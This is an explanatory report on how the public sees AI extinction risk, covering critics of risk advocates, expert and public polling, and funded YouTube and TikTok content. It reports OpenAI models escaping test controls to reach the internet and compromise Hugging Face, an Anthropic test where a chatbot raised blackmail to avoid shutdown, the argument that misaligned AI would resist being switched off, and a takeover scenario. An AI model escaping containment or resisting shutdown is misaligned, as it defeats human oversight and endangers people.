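# Public perception of AI risk and the online dispute over whether those who warn of it are credible

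## Who warns that AI could end humanity, and who says they should not be believed?

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. AI-risk advocates are people who publicly warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction and ask for action. Some work at the companies that build the most capable systems, while others want all work on superhuman AI to stop. Since 2025 they have taken the warning to mass audiences on YouTube, TikTok and X, where many replies are about who pays the advocates, what they want and whether they mean what they say.

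### The argument in outline

Versions differ, but most of them run through four steps.

1. AI systems become more capable than people at nearly everything, AI research included. The usual route is recursive self-improvement: an AI system designs a better AI system, which designs a better one again, and so on. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, writes that this was an abstract, futuristic idea until recently, and that the skill of current systems at programming, mathematics and research now makes it plausible.
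2. Nobody fully controls what these systems aim at. Developers train a model on examples and rewards; they do not write out its goals line by line. Alignment, the problem of matching a model's behaviour and apparent objectives to what people want, remains unsolved. In July 2026, as Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test got around the controls that should have kept them off the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face, an AI start-up.
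3. Companies and countries race. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and each country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone.
4. People lose control. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and harder to reach once somebody has switched you off. A capable system with the wrong goal would therefore have reason to gather resources and to resist shutdown. If it also plans and hacks better than people do, they may be unable to stop it, and humanity could die as a by-product.

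Some of these steps have more support than others. The company employees confirm the race and say their employers believe they could be close to automating AI research. The Hugging Face break-in is relevant to the second step. The fourth step is an argument about systems that do not exist yet, and the employees support it only in part. They write of AI outrunning "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", but do not mention extinction. Conitzer argues that people do not even have clear frameworks for thinking about how recursive self-improvement would turn out.

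### From mailing lists to YouTube

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, debated superhuman AI on internet mailing lists in the 1990s and later wrote about it at length on the blog LessWrong. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, which gave the worry about such AI an academic form and many more readers.

Much of the early work and funding on AI risk came from two overlapping movements. The rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, tries to improve how people reason. Effective altruism tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade to persuade elite institutions to take the risk seriously, and people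 who came up through this effort found jobs in AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Two of the most influential donors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, also invested early in Anthropic, an AI company whose founders promised to be more careful than their rivals. Critics of the movement repeatedly cite those investments.

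In May 2023 many of the best-known figures in AI signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers kept the statement to one sentence because they thought people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. It doesn't specify a mechanism, date or policy, so people who agreed on little else could sign it.

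Those warning about AI next addressed the general public. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had spent decades on research and concluded that it would come too late. In 2025 they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title summarises its thesis. 80,000 Hours turned the book's scenario into a video; an earlier film on its channel had passed 10 million views. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that spread far beyond the field. Later that month a group of AI pioneers said that the world was not ready for a rapid "intelligence explosion", as Olson (2026) reported in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*.

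As the audience for these warnings grew, people increasingly called those who issued them "doomers". In the 2000s the word meant someone who expected oil shortages to bring down industrial society, and around 2018 it became an internet meme about a despairing young man. In arguments about AI it is mostly hostile. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that political action committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump apply it to the AI safety community at large. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology. Academics use the word too. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a University College London team observes that many AI "doomers" build these systems day to day. The related slang "p(doom)" means a person's estimate of the probability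 of catastrophe.

### Four kinds of critic

Some critics think the danger will not arise because nobody will build a system that is both capable enough and hostile enough to end humanity. The most prominent is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of modern machine learning. He has long argued that today's language models lack the understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan that human-level intelligence needs, and that engineers will design safe objectives into whatever comes later. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes this position as a scenario called "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI", with a risk below 0.01%. Many researchers have shared LeCun's doubt about capability. In a poll of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general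 intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever a person can. The poll predates much of the progress Conitzer describes, and the doubt has become harder to defend. The claim about safe objectives does not depend on that doubt and needs its own argument.

Other critics complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is doing now. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money going to the opposing camps has polarised the field just when the technology's effects on civil rights need more attention. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, likewise want policymakers to work on risks the public already worries about and to stop speculating about future ones. This argument assumes that the two kinds of work compete for limited attention, but not that the risk of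 extinction is zero.

Other critics see the warnings as a sales pitch. They argue that talk of godlike machines excites investors and frightens the public into demanding regulation so expensive that newcomers can never challenge the leading companies. In *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, Ough (2026) reports the researcher Parker Thayer's version of this argument, which points out that Moskovitz and Tallinn fund AI-risk groups while holding stakes in Anthropic. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, replied that he agreed.

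The financial ties are real, but they may not explain the warnings. Moskovitz and Tallinn would say they invested in Anthropic to steer it. In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute, one of the main campaigning groups, published a statement titled *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), which suggests that the group is not trying to promote the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and himself an advocate, denies that the warnings are meant to help the labs, but he still sees "a real risk" that many in the movement are too cosy with them.

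The last group thinks that slowing down is the greater danger. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a more moderate pace in September 2026, President Trump rejected the idea, saying that the United States leads China and "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). He conceded that the country could add guardrails. A person can hold this view and still think the risk is serious, if they think a rival would take the same risk with less care.

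### What experts believe

Individual estimates of the probability of "doom" from AI cover almost the whole scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, Yudkowsky above 95%, and the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. These figures are hard to compare because many of the people who give them name no date, and "doom" sometimes means extinction and sometimes a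 permanent loss of human power.

Surveys also include less famous researchers. In the most recent one, from November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, according to Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. A researcher could hold that view for reasons unrelated to extinction.

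In June 2026, researchers from the University of Queensland and MIT published the judgements of 272 experts, consulted anonymously over three rounds. According to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), the experts thought 18 of 24 types of risk were more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years if nobody acts. With practical countermeasures, the number fell to five. "Catastrophic" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The result is alarming, but it is not an estimate of extinction risk, since one very bad cyberattack could meet the financial threshold.

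The Forecasting Research Institute got a similar answer over a longer horizon from its regular panel of AI specialists and "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting contests). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that, in a survey that closed in June 2026, both groups thought a major AI-driven harmful event was more likely than not by 2050. Within nine months, the panel had also raised its expectations of AI's overall impact, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

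The most quoted number for extinction itself is older. It comes from a 2023 survey in which the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely future advances were to end in "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 people. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questionnaire and declined to take part. He objected that many of the questions presuppose the doomers' point of view, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it worded the question four ways and got a median of 5% on three and 10% on the other. This answers the worry that the result depended on one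 phrase, but it does less to answer Dietterich's objection, since people who dislike the whole approach may never respond. Of about 20,000 researchers invited, 2,778 took part.

O'Donovan and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by asking researchers an open question about what one thing worries them most about AI. Of more than 4,000 researchers, 3.4% named existential risk, 4.0% named alignment and control, and 10.6% named malicious use, the most common answer. O'Donovan and colleagues treat this as a corrective to the prominence of extinction in public debate. It is a weaker corrective than it looks because the two surveys measure different things. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may well worry more about disinformation. The answers also date from June and July 2024, and only 7.6% of the people contacted responded.

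Experts closer to the subject seem more concerned about AI risk. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, though academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading labs. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. The sceptics may be unworried because they have not done the reading, as advocates can argue, but it is just as likely on this evidence that people who already find the argument persuasive are the ones who read up on it.

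Past accuracy does not show whether superforecasters or AI experts are more credible about the risk of extinction from AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers scored both groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall.

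Some critics conclude that numbers like these are too unreliable to guide policy. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) worries about extinction but sympathizes with this view, because scientific institutions are slow on purpose. Cotra also illustrates the downside of waiting for them with the example of climate change. Svante Arrhenius first estimated global warming from carbon dioxide in 1896, perhaps eighty years before scientists reached a consensus.

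### The claim, the speaker and the policy

LeCun disputes the claim that AI could end humanity, Thayer challenges the motives of the people who make it, and Trump disputes the proposed remedy. People online confuse these disputes and treat a successful argument in one as if it settled another.

Objections like Thayer's concern source credibility, or how far an audience believes a speaker. Researchers usually divide it into perceived expertise (whether the speaker seems to know the subject) and perceived trustworthiness (whether the speaker seems honest). Both are judgements by the audience, so a speaker's credibility does not settle whether the speaker is right.

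Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is above 10%. Whether that is true depends on how AI systems develop and what people do about them, not on his salary. His credibility, however, depends on the audience. Few would deny his expertise, but a viewer who suspects a marketing campaign will see an employee promoting the product. Hall, by contrast, remarks that no public relations team would have approved the message.

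A third question is whether governments should slow AI down, and a viewer could believe Hubinger completely and still answer no. One expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks an agreement to slow the race could be harder to reach than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, will not predict the future and regards the incidents so far as security failures, but he still supports precautions and thinks better security practices are the more attainable place to start.

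## How many people believe that AI could destroy humanity, and how much does the belief matter to them?

Americans' general worry about AI rose sharply in 2023 and has hardly moved since. It is harder to say how many of them expect AI to destroy humanity, because published figures run from 27% to 73% depending on the question. Clearer evidence shows that, in the summer of 2026, few of the people who expected extinction ranked AI among their most important political issues.

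### General worry about AI

Our World in Data points out that long-run, comparable data on opinions about AI are rare. One of the better series comes from the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American research organisation. Since 2021 it has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Among the 3,488 adults surveyed in late June 2026 for Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally.

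Most of the increase came between December 2022 and August 2023, when the "more concerned" share rose from 38% to 52%. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The wording of the question changed after the first survey in 2021 (Pew Research Center, 2026), but the jump came later, so the new wording can't explain it. The release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 is the most obvious explanation. Among adults under 30, however, the share has continued to rise, from 42% in 2023 to 55% now.

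Pollsters also ask about the speed of AI development. In October 2026, 64% of Americans told the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research that AI is developing "too fast", as Bull reports in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives almost the same figure, 63%, for February, before the autumn's wave of public warnings. In May, 71% said the same in answer to a similar question from the polling company YouGov (2026). Differences of this size between pollsters are normal, so it is risky to infer a trend from any two polls by different firms.

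British opinion is also more negative than positive, with a large group in the middle. In April 2026 the pollster Opinium surveyed 2,000 UK residents aged 16 and over for King's College London. According to Simperl (2026), 41% agreed with the statement "I am afraid of AI" and 28% disagreed, while 24% agreed that AI is positive for humanity, 39% disagreed and 31% chose neither. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten were worried about the economic effects. YouGov found that most Britons are concerned that AI could threaten humanity. Even so, about half use AI every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*.

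### Four ways to ask about the end of humanity

A person can be concerned about AI in daily life without having thought about extinction. Four American polls included more direct questions about humanity's survival: Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yahoo/YouGov (2025), YouGov (2026) and a poll by the political magazine The Argument, reported in Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

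| Poll | Date and sample | What respondents judged | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026; US adults | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% concerned (38% very, 35% somewhat) |
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025; 1,770 US adults | Likelihood that "AI will destroy humanity" at some point in the future | 53% likely (20% very, 34% somewhat, before rounding) |
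| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026; 1,099 US citizens | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 45% concerned (18% very, 27% somewhat) |
| Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026; 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |

The highest figure comes from the poll with the softest wording. To be concerned that something "could potentially" threaten survival, a respondent only has to think it possible and bad. Calling extinction likely is a much stronger claim. Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of doom at 10–20%, would count among the concerned in Quinnipiac's poll, but if he took "likely" literally, he would be among the 73% of The Argument's sample who did not call extinction likely. Quinnipiac's poll also came after the September warnings, so part of the difference may reflect a real change of opinion.

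The Yahoo/YouGov and YouGov polls are useful to compare because the same company ran them, five months apart. In October 2025, respondents rated a list of predictions about AI as very likely, somewhat likely, not very likely or not likely at all, with no "not sure" option. They split 53% to 47% between likely and not likely on the prediction that AI would destroy humanity. In the spring of 2026, respondents were asked how concerned they were about AI ending the human race, and this time they could answer "not sure". 18% did so, while 45% were concerned and 38% were not.

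Among the 83% who gave an opinion, 54% were concerned (45% of all respondents), almost exactly the Yahoo/YouGov figure. The missing "not sure" option is therefore enough to account for the whole gap. It may not be the true cause, since likelihood differs from concern and unsure people who have to choose may lean one way. But nothing in the two polls suggests that anyone changed their mind between October and April.

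The gap between Yahoo/YouGov's 53% and The Argument's 27% is larger and probably has several causes. Yahoo/YouGov set no time limit, so a respondent could be thinking of the year 2500. "Destroy humanity" can also mean ruining it, whereas extinction means that everybody dies. And 34 of the 53 points come from people who chose "somewhat likely", the weaker of the two "likely" answers on a four-step scale. The 20% who chose "very likely" are closer to The Argument's result. The Argument also surveyed only registered voters, while Yahoo/YouGov surveyed all adults. Both numbers can be sound measurements of different things, but quoting the 53% as the share of Americans who expect AI to kill everyone reads too much into it.

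### How firm are the answers?

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, which survey researchers call agreement bias, or acquiescence. The Yahoo/YouGov poll shows signs of it. 61% thought it likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence", and 63% thought it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it. The shares total 124%, so nearly a quarter of the sample must have called both likely. Both predictions could be true, because people could lose control of a machine no smarter than they are, but it seems unlikely that a quarter of Americans hold that view.

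In the same poll, 47% of respondents said AI would have a mostly negative rather than a mostly positive effect on humanity. Just afterward, 53% said AI was likely to destroy humanity. So at least one respondent in twenty thought destruction was likely but did not say the effect would be mostly negative. Some may have been weighing the chance of a bad outcome against the chance of a good one. Others were probably using "destroy" loosely, or answering each question without checking it against the last.

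People who have never considered a question often form an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind, and naming a threat can bring it to mind. In March 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Soon afterwards, 45% said the same of AI alone, although concern about technology in general should be at least as common, since it includes AI. The gap is small enough to be sampling error, so it is only weak evidence that naming AI raises concern.

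Asking people the same question twice helps show whether they are making up their opinions on the spot. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,241 Americans in February–March and again in June–July. The correlation between their first and second answers about how AI will affect the country over ten years was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect consistency and 0 none. The correlation for how often they had used AI in the past month was 0.66, so general views of AI seem about as steady as reports of using it. Annenberg didn't ask about extinction. Most people have less experience to draw on for that subject, so their answers could well be less stable.

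Individuals can change their answers while the overall result stays the same. When YouGov asked 20,810 American adults in 2023 how concerned they were about AI causing the end of the human race, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Three years later, as the table shows, the figures were 18% and 27%, despite continued argument, a bestselling book and videos with millions of views. Concern then rose in September 2026, mainly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, compared with 44% of conservatives, about the same as in 2023.

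### Other worries come first

Extinction from AI looks like a much less prominent concern when people can compare it with other dangers. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 63% were very concerned about deepfakes, 54% about the loss of privacy, 45% about AI replacing human jobs and 18% about the end of the human race. When asked about extinction itself, people tend to think of causes other than AI. YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 US citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and the most common choices were nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%) and a pandemic (26%). When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

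In October 2025 Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decision-making, asked a small sample of 403 Americans to rate sixteen possible concerns about AI from "not at all concerned" to "extremely concerned". Respondents saw the concerns one at a time, in random order. Travis M., in *What concerns people about AI?*, reports that misinformation came first, followed by scams, authoritarian control and job losses. The suffering of AI systems came last by a wide margin. Superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people in essentially all domains, ranked somewhere below job losses. Concern about superintelligence is an imperfect measure of concern about extinction, because the short definition mentions only ability and a respondent might think superintelligence would be wonderful.

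Respondents who worried more about one item on that list also tended to worry more about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48 between any two concerns. Worry about extinction therefore tended to accompany worry about present harms, though the complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms may still hold for newspapers and parliaments.

The Seismic Foundation surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe and found that they expect AI to worsen almost everything they care about, including relationships, their children's chances of finding work, and inequality. The Swedish think tank Futurion repeated the survey in *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* (2026) ("AI is expected to worsen almost everything"). It asked Swedes how big a problem various social issues are today and whether AI will make each better or worse within five years. Swedes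 were more pessimistic than people in the five countries of the original study. Because the questions start from problems people already have, they are useful for learning where AI affects people's lives but provide little information about their views on extinction.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) made a more direct comparison by testing messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The test measured what might move people to act, so a respondent could fully believe the extinction message and still score it low.

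### Why so few people rank it as an issue

Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they rank it against other issues, which is different from whether they agree with a statement about it. The Argument measured both in the same sample of voters and found that 27% thought extinction likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A full breakdown shows that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

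About 2% of voters therefore both expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two issues. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes these figures rough, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made almost no difference to whether a voter treated it as a priority. A top-two question is a harsh test, since an issue can matter a good deal to a voter and still come third behind prices and health care. The poll also predates September 2026, when the salience of AI jumped.

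The simplest explanation is that many people who tell pollsters AI is "likely" to destroy humanity don't really believe it. They answer that way because AI makes them uneasy and the question lets them say so. The odd combinations of answers in the Yahoo/YouGov poll support this reading. Similarly, some respondents may find the idea absurd but answer "likely" to complain about technology companies, and their answers look the same as those of people who are uneasy about AI.

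Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results for The Argument, argue instead that the danger stays theoretical as long as voters don't see it in their own lives. People do seem to see the harm as distant. In the Clearer Thinking study, 43% were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, while only 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults and found that 48.6% considered AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% considered it that risky for the average American. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* adds that people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth, which would make a fast-approaching danger feel remote.

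If distance is the reason, opinion should move quickly once something comes close, as it did with data centres. Opposition to new ones in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% in the four months between Annenberg's two surveys, while the share expecting AI to be bad for the country barely changed. Jain compares the situation to abortion before the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, when polls already showed that overturning *Roe* was unpopular, but not how badly Republicans would suffer when it happened.

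Helplessness could produce the same pattern, since voters may believe that regulation would work but see no candidate whose election would bring it about. This explanation fits the polls better than a belief that nobody can prevent a catastrophe, which would also give people little reason to vote on it. Most Americans evidently think something can be done about AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate it, and in Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

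## What do people see about AI risk on video platforms, and who pays for it?

Most videos about AI on TikTok and YouTube show people using it, whether to make jokes, find work or edit films. A small share warn of extinction, though a few of these have reached millions of viewers. Nonprofits that fear AI have paid for some of the warnings, while a group backed by AI executives and investors has offered creators money to promote American AI.

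### What 25,000 videos are about

The broadest survey of this material is *Memes > Doom*, by the newsletter Free Systems. Free Systems searched both platforms for keywords tied to positive or negative feelings about AI and collected about 25,000 videos posted in 2026, with more than 2 billion views in total. It transcribed them with speech-recognition software and had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, sort them in three passes. The first pass picked out relevant videos and judged their stance on AI, the second rechecked those judgements more strictly, and the third gave each video a topic from a fixed list. Free Systems checked samples by hand to set the cut-offs and weighted topics by views.

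Videos embracing AI outnumbered videos resisting it by roughly three to one. These were the main topics on each side:

| Videos embracing AI | Share | Videos resisting AI | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memes and effects | 43% | Creative theft | 22% |
| Career and productivity | 25% | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
| Creative tools | 15% | Job losses | 13% |
| Education and learning | 8% | General dislike of AI | 13% |
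| AI companions | 4% | Existential risk | 8% |
| Scientific breakthroughs | 1% | Energy and data centres | 6% |

The complaint that AI steals from artists and spoils their work is the largest and most organised topic of resistance, though well short of a majority. On TikTok, people making this complaint share hashtags such as #stopAIart, encourage each other to commission human artists and coordinate requests to take down AI content. About a third as many videos cover existential risk. If the same ratio holds for views, existential risk accounts for only about 2% of the total.

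Poll respondents also rank extinction below deepfakes and jobs, but artists' grievances do not stand out in polls as they do on TikTok, probably because people who make videos for a living are among those whose work AI imitates. Many of the most popular existential-risk videos, by contrast, show Geoffrey Hinton giving his opinion or summarise what other well-known figures think, so the argument reaches TikTok largely second-hand. Some creators add their own interpretation, and one warns that AI "can be very demonic".

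The three-to-one ratio does not show that people like AI. One newsletter reader objected that views aren't endorsement, since platforms push AI content at people who may watch it only to sneer. Another questioned whether memes belong on the positive side, because a clip of dancing animals uses AI without expressing an opinion about it. Removing memes and effects would cut the lead to about 1.7 to one, if the shares and the ratio are comparable. Free Systems accepts part of this criticism. It prefers the words "adopters" and "resisters", and treats the ratio as evidence that people are absorbing AI into their lives.

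Alarm was scarce on YouTube before ChatGPT, too. Schwarz and Unselt (2024), in *Rage against the machine?*, studied videos from 2018, when public attention to AI was at a temporary peak. They looked at how much threat each video attributed to AI and how much efficacy, the term in risk communication research for the capacity to do something about a threat. They found four patterns: high threat, no threat, high efficacy, and a balance of threat and efficacy. The balanced and no-threat videos were the most common. Schwarz and Unselt judged that these mostly positive or neutral videos did not deal adequately with the risks or with what society should do about them. That judgement depends on a view of what good risk communication requires, and someone who thinks the risks are small could reasonably reject it. The two studies' methods differ too much for their results to show a trend.

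### The channels that specialise in AI risk

A handful of YouTube channels cover AI risk regularly. Singh, who runs a fellowship for creators in the field, lists Rob Miles, AI in Context, Species and Doom Debates among its mentors. Researchers have also begun to appear on camera. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who founded the non-profit Palisade Research, appeared in a viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders and in the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about AI risk. The trailer has 5.8 million views on YouTube.

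AI in Context belongs to 80,000 Hours, which has published unusually detailed accounts of its costs and results. The channel's first long film, released in 2025, retells *AI 2027*, a scenario co-written by Daniel Kokotajlo in which AI takes over AI research and, in one of two endings, kills everyone. 80,000 Hours expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. By December 2025 the film had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watch time, and had brought in about 197,000 new subscribers. The average viewer watched nine or ten minutes, a little under a third of the film. It cost about $160,000 including staff time, or $18 per thousand views.

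The makers think the subject was probably a major factor in the film's success. A BBC World Service video about *AI 2027* also did unusually well, and another YouTuber's video did eight times as well as her average. The makers also credit the film's story and cinematic look, which they attribute to a producer from the film world and the presenter, Aric Floyd, a former actor. Floyd knows the subject well and comes across as earnest, and the script cites serious researchers. 80,000 Hours announced the film to its mailing list of 500,000 people. After the launch, the team kept testing new titles and thumbnails, which it calls crucial.

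All of these explanations are plausible, but two films are too few to separate them. The second film, about the episode in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", had the same presenter and cost slightly more. It reached 2.7 million views, but had been out for three months less than the first. The YouTuber Hank Green urged his followers to watch it twice, but this had no noticeable effect on the number of views. That fits the idea that much of the first film's success came from its subject, although the makers also think the second film was less novel and had a weaker emotional climax.

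Nobody knows how the films affected viewers' opinions. 80,000 Hours has no good data on who watches or whether they change their behaviour. It would like viewers to do something afterwards but isn't sure what, so the gap that Schwarz and Unselt saw in the videos of 2018 remains even on a channel devoted to the risk. Another critic, Matt Reardon, complained that the *AI 2027* film doesn't make an argument. A story can hold people's attention without giving a sceptic any reason to believe it, and the makers' list of what worked has much more about craft than about evidence.

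### "Blackmail" becomes "murder"

Drew Spartz runs the channel Species, which has more than 300,000 subscribers. One of his videos covered a test by Anthropic in which a chatbot raised the possibility of using blackmail so that nobody would switch it off. The video flopped at first. He told an audience of creators in Berkeley that he then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper. The video went on to reach 10 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, which reported the talk.

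This is one creator's account of one video. YouTube might have started recommending it for some other reason, and nobody tested the two titles side by side. Still, the account is plausible. People decide whether to click before hearing the argument, so the title can determine whether a video flops or becomes a hit. A creator who chooses the milder word may lose most of the audience to someone who doesn't.

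Spartz took the most frightening detail in a real paper and put it in the title, but a title leaves out the set-up. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026) ("Who is making us anxious about AI"), an article on a Chinese business site, points out that Anthropic's researchers had deliberately closed off the model's acceptable options before it chose blackmail. According to the article, nobody had observed the behaviour in real use, and headlines and short videos dropped these qualifications. A viewer who later learns of them may feel cheated, even though the title referred to something in the paper.

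80,000 Hours found that attention-grabbing phrases such as "dark reign" didn't necessarily improve a title. AI enthusiasts and opponents face pressure to exaggerate too, as AI-risk advocates do. The videos in Free Systems' sample include "job search just became unfair" from an enthusiast and "Every Reason Why I Hate AI and You Should Too" from an opponent. But advocates have more to lose by exaggerating, because they are asking people to believe something that already sounds exaggerated.

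Spartz has since moved from industry news towards stories about how superhuman AI could take over the world, because storytelling evokes "the most primal caveman emotion". Viewers have much less to check in a story about the future than in an experiment, where they can look up what the researchers did.

### Who pays for the warnings

ControlAI, a British non-profit, pays established creators to cover AI risk because they reach far more people than its own YouTube channel does. All the videos on that channel in 2025 and early 2026 got just over 8,000 views between them, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million. An episode of Hank Green's SciShow, which ControlAI also sponsored, got 1.8 million. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, says the aim is to close a "massive awareness gap" with the public.

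The Future of Life Institute runs a funding programme for creators. By April 2026, about a year after its launch, it had supported 30 projects, and its application form gave a planned budget of $100,000 a month. On its *Digital Media Accelerator* page, the institute describes AI companies as "recklessly racing" to build systems they cannot control. According to a notice on Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Digital Media Accelerator* page, the programme is looking for people who already have a following and can explain subjects such as misaligned goals or the concentration of power in big technology companies. The institute has also recommended a $250,000 grant to "engage storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media", according to its *AI Narrative Project* (2026).

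The institute's conventional advertising is on a larger scale. Huxiu reports that the institute spent $8 million on advertisements in key American states that used a mother's account of her child's suicide to argue for AI regulation. The public relations firm People First openly advertised for creators to join a campaign called Protect What's Human, seeking builders, teachers, parents, musicians or veterans. Public relations firms have long used ordinary people to deliver messages, and viewers might well mistake such a video for a spontaneous opinion if it had no label.

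The Frame Fellowship trains creators instead of buying single videos. Frame Fellowship's *The Quest To Find The Next Big Communicators In AI Safety* explains that its founders wanted to find "the next Rob Miles" and ran their first course in San Francisco from January to March 2026. The eight-week programme covers flights, housing, meals, a stipend and production, according to a listing for *The Frame Fellowship*. A fellow's fundraising page on Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, lists Manifund among the organisations presenting the fellowship and ControlAI among its partners. Frame Fellowship later announced a second group of 14 creators.

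Frame requires fellows to devote 60% of what they publish during the eight weeks to AI's effects on society, but it doesn't prescribe a conclusion. Videos about automation at work count as much as videos about catastrophe, and one fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly posts about jobs. The organisers probably have more influence through their choice of people, because creators who already share the funder's worries don't need to be told what to say. For the second group, they looked for past engagement with AI safety, among other qualities, and the mentors include several of the channels that specialise in AI risk.

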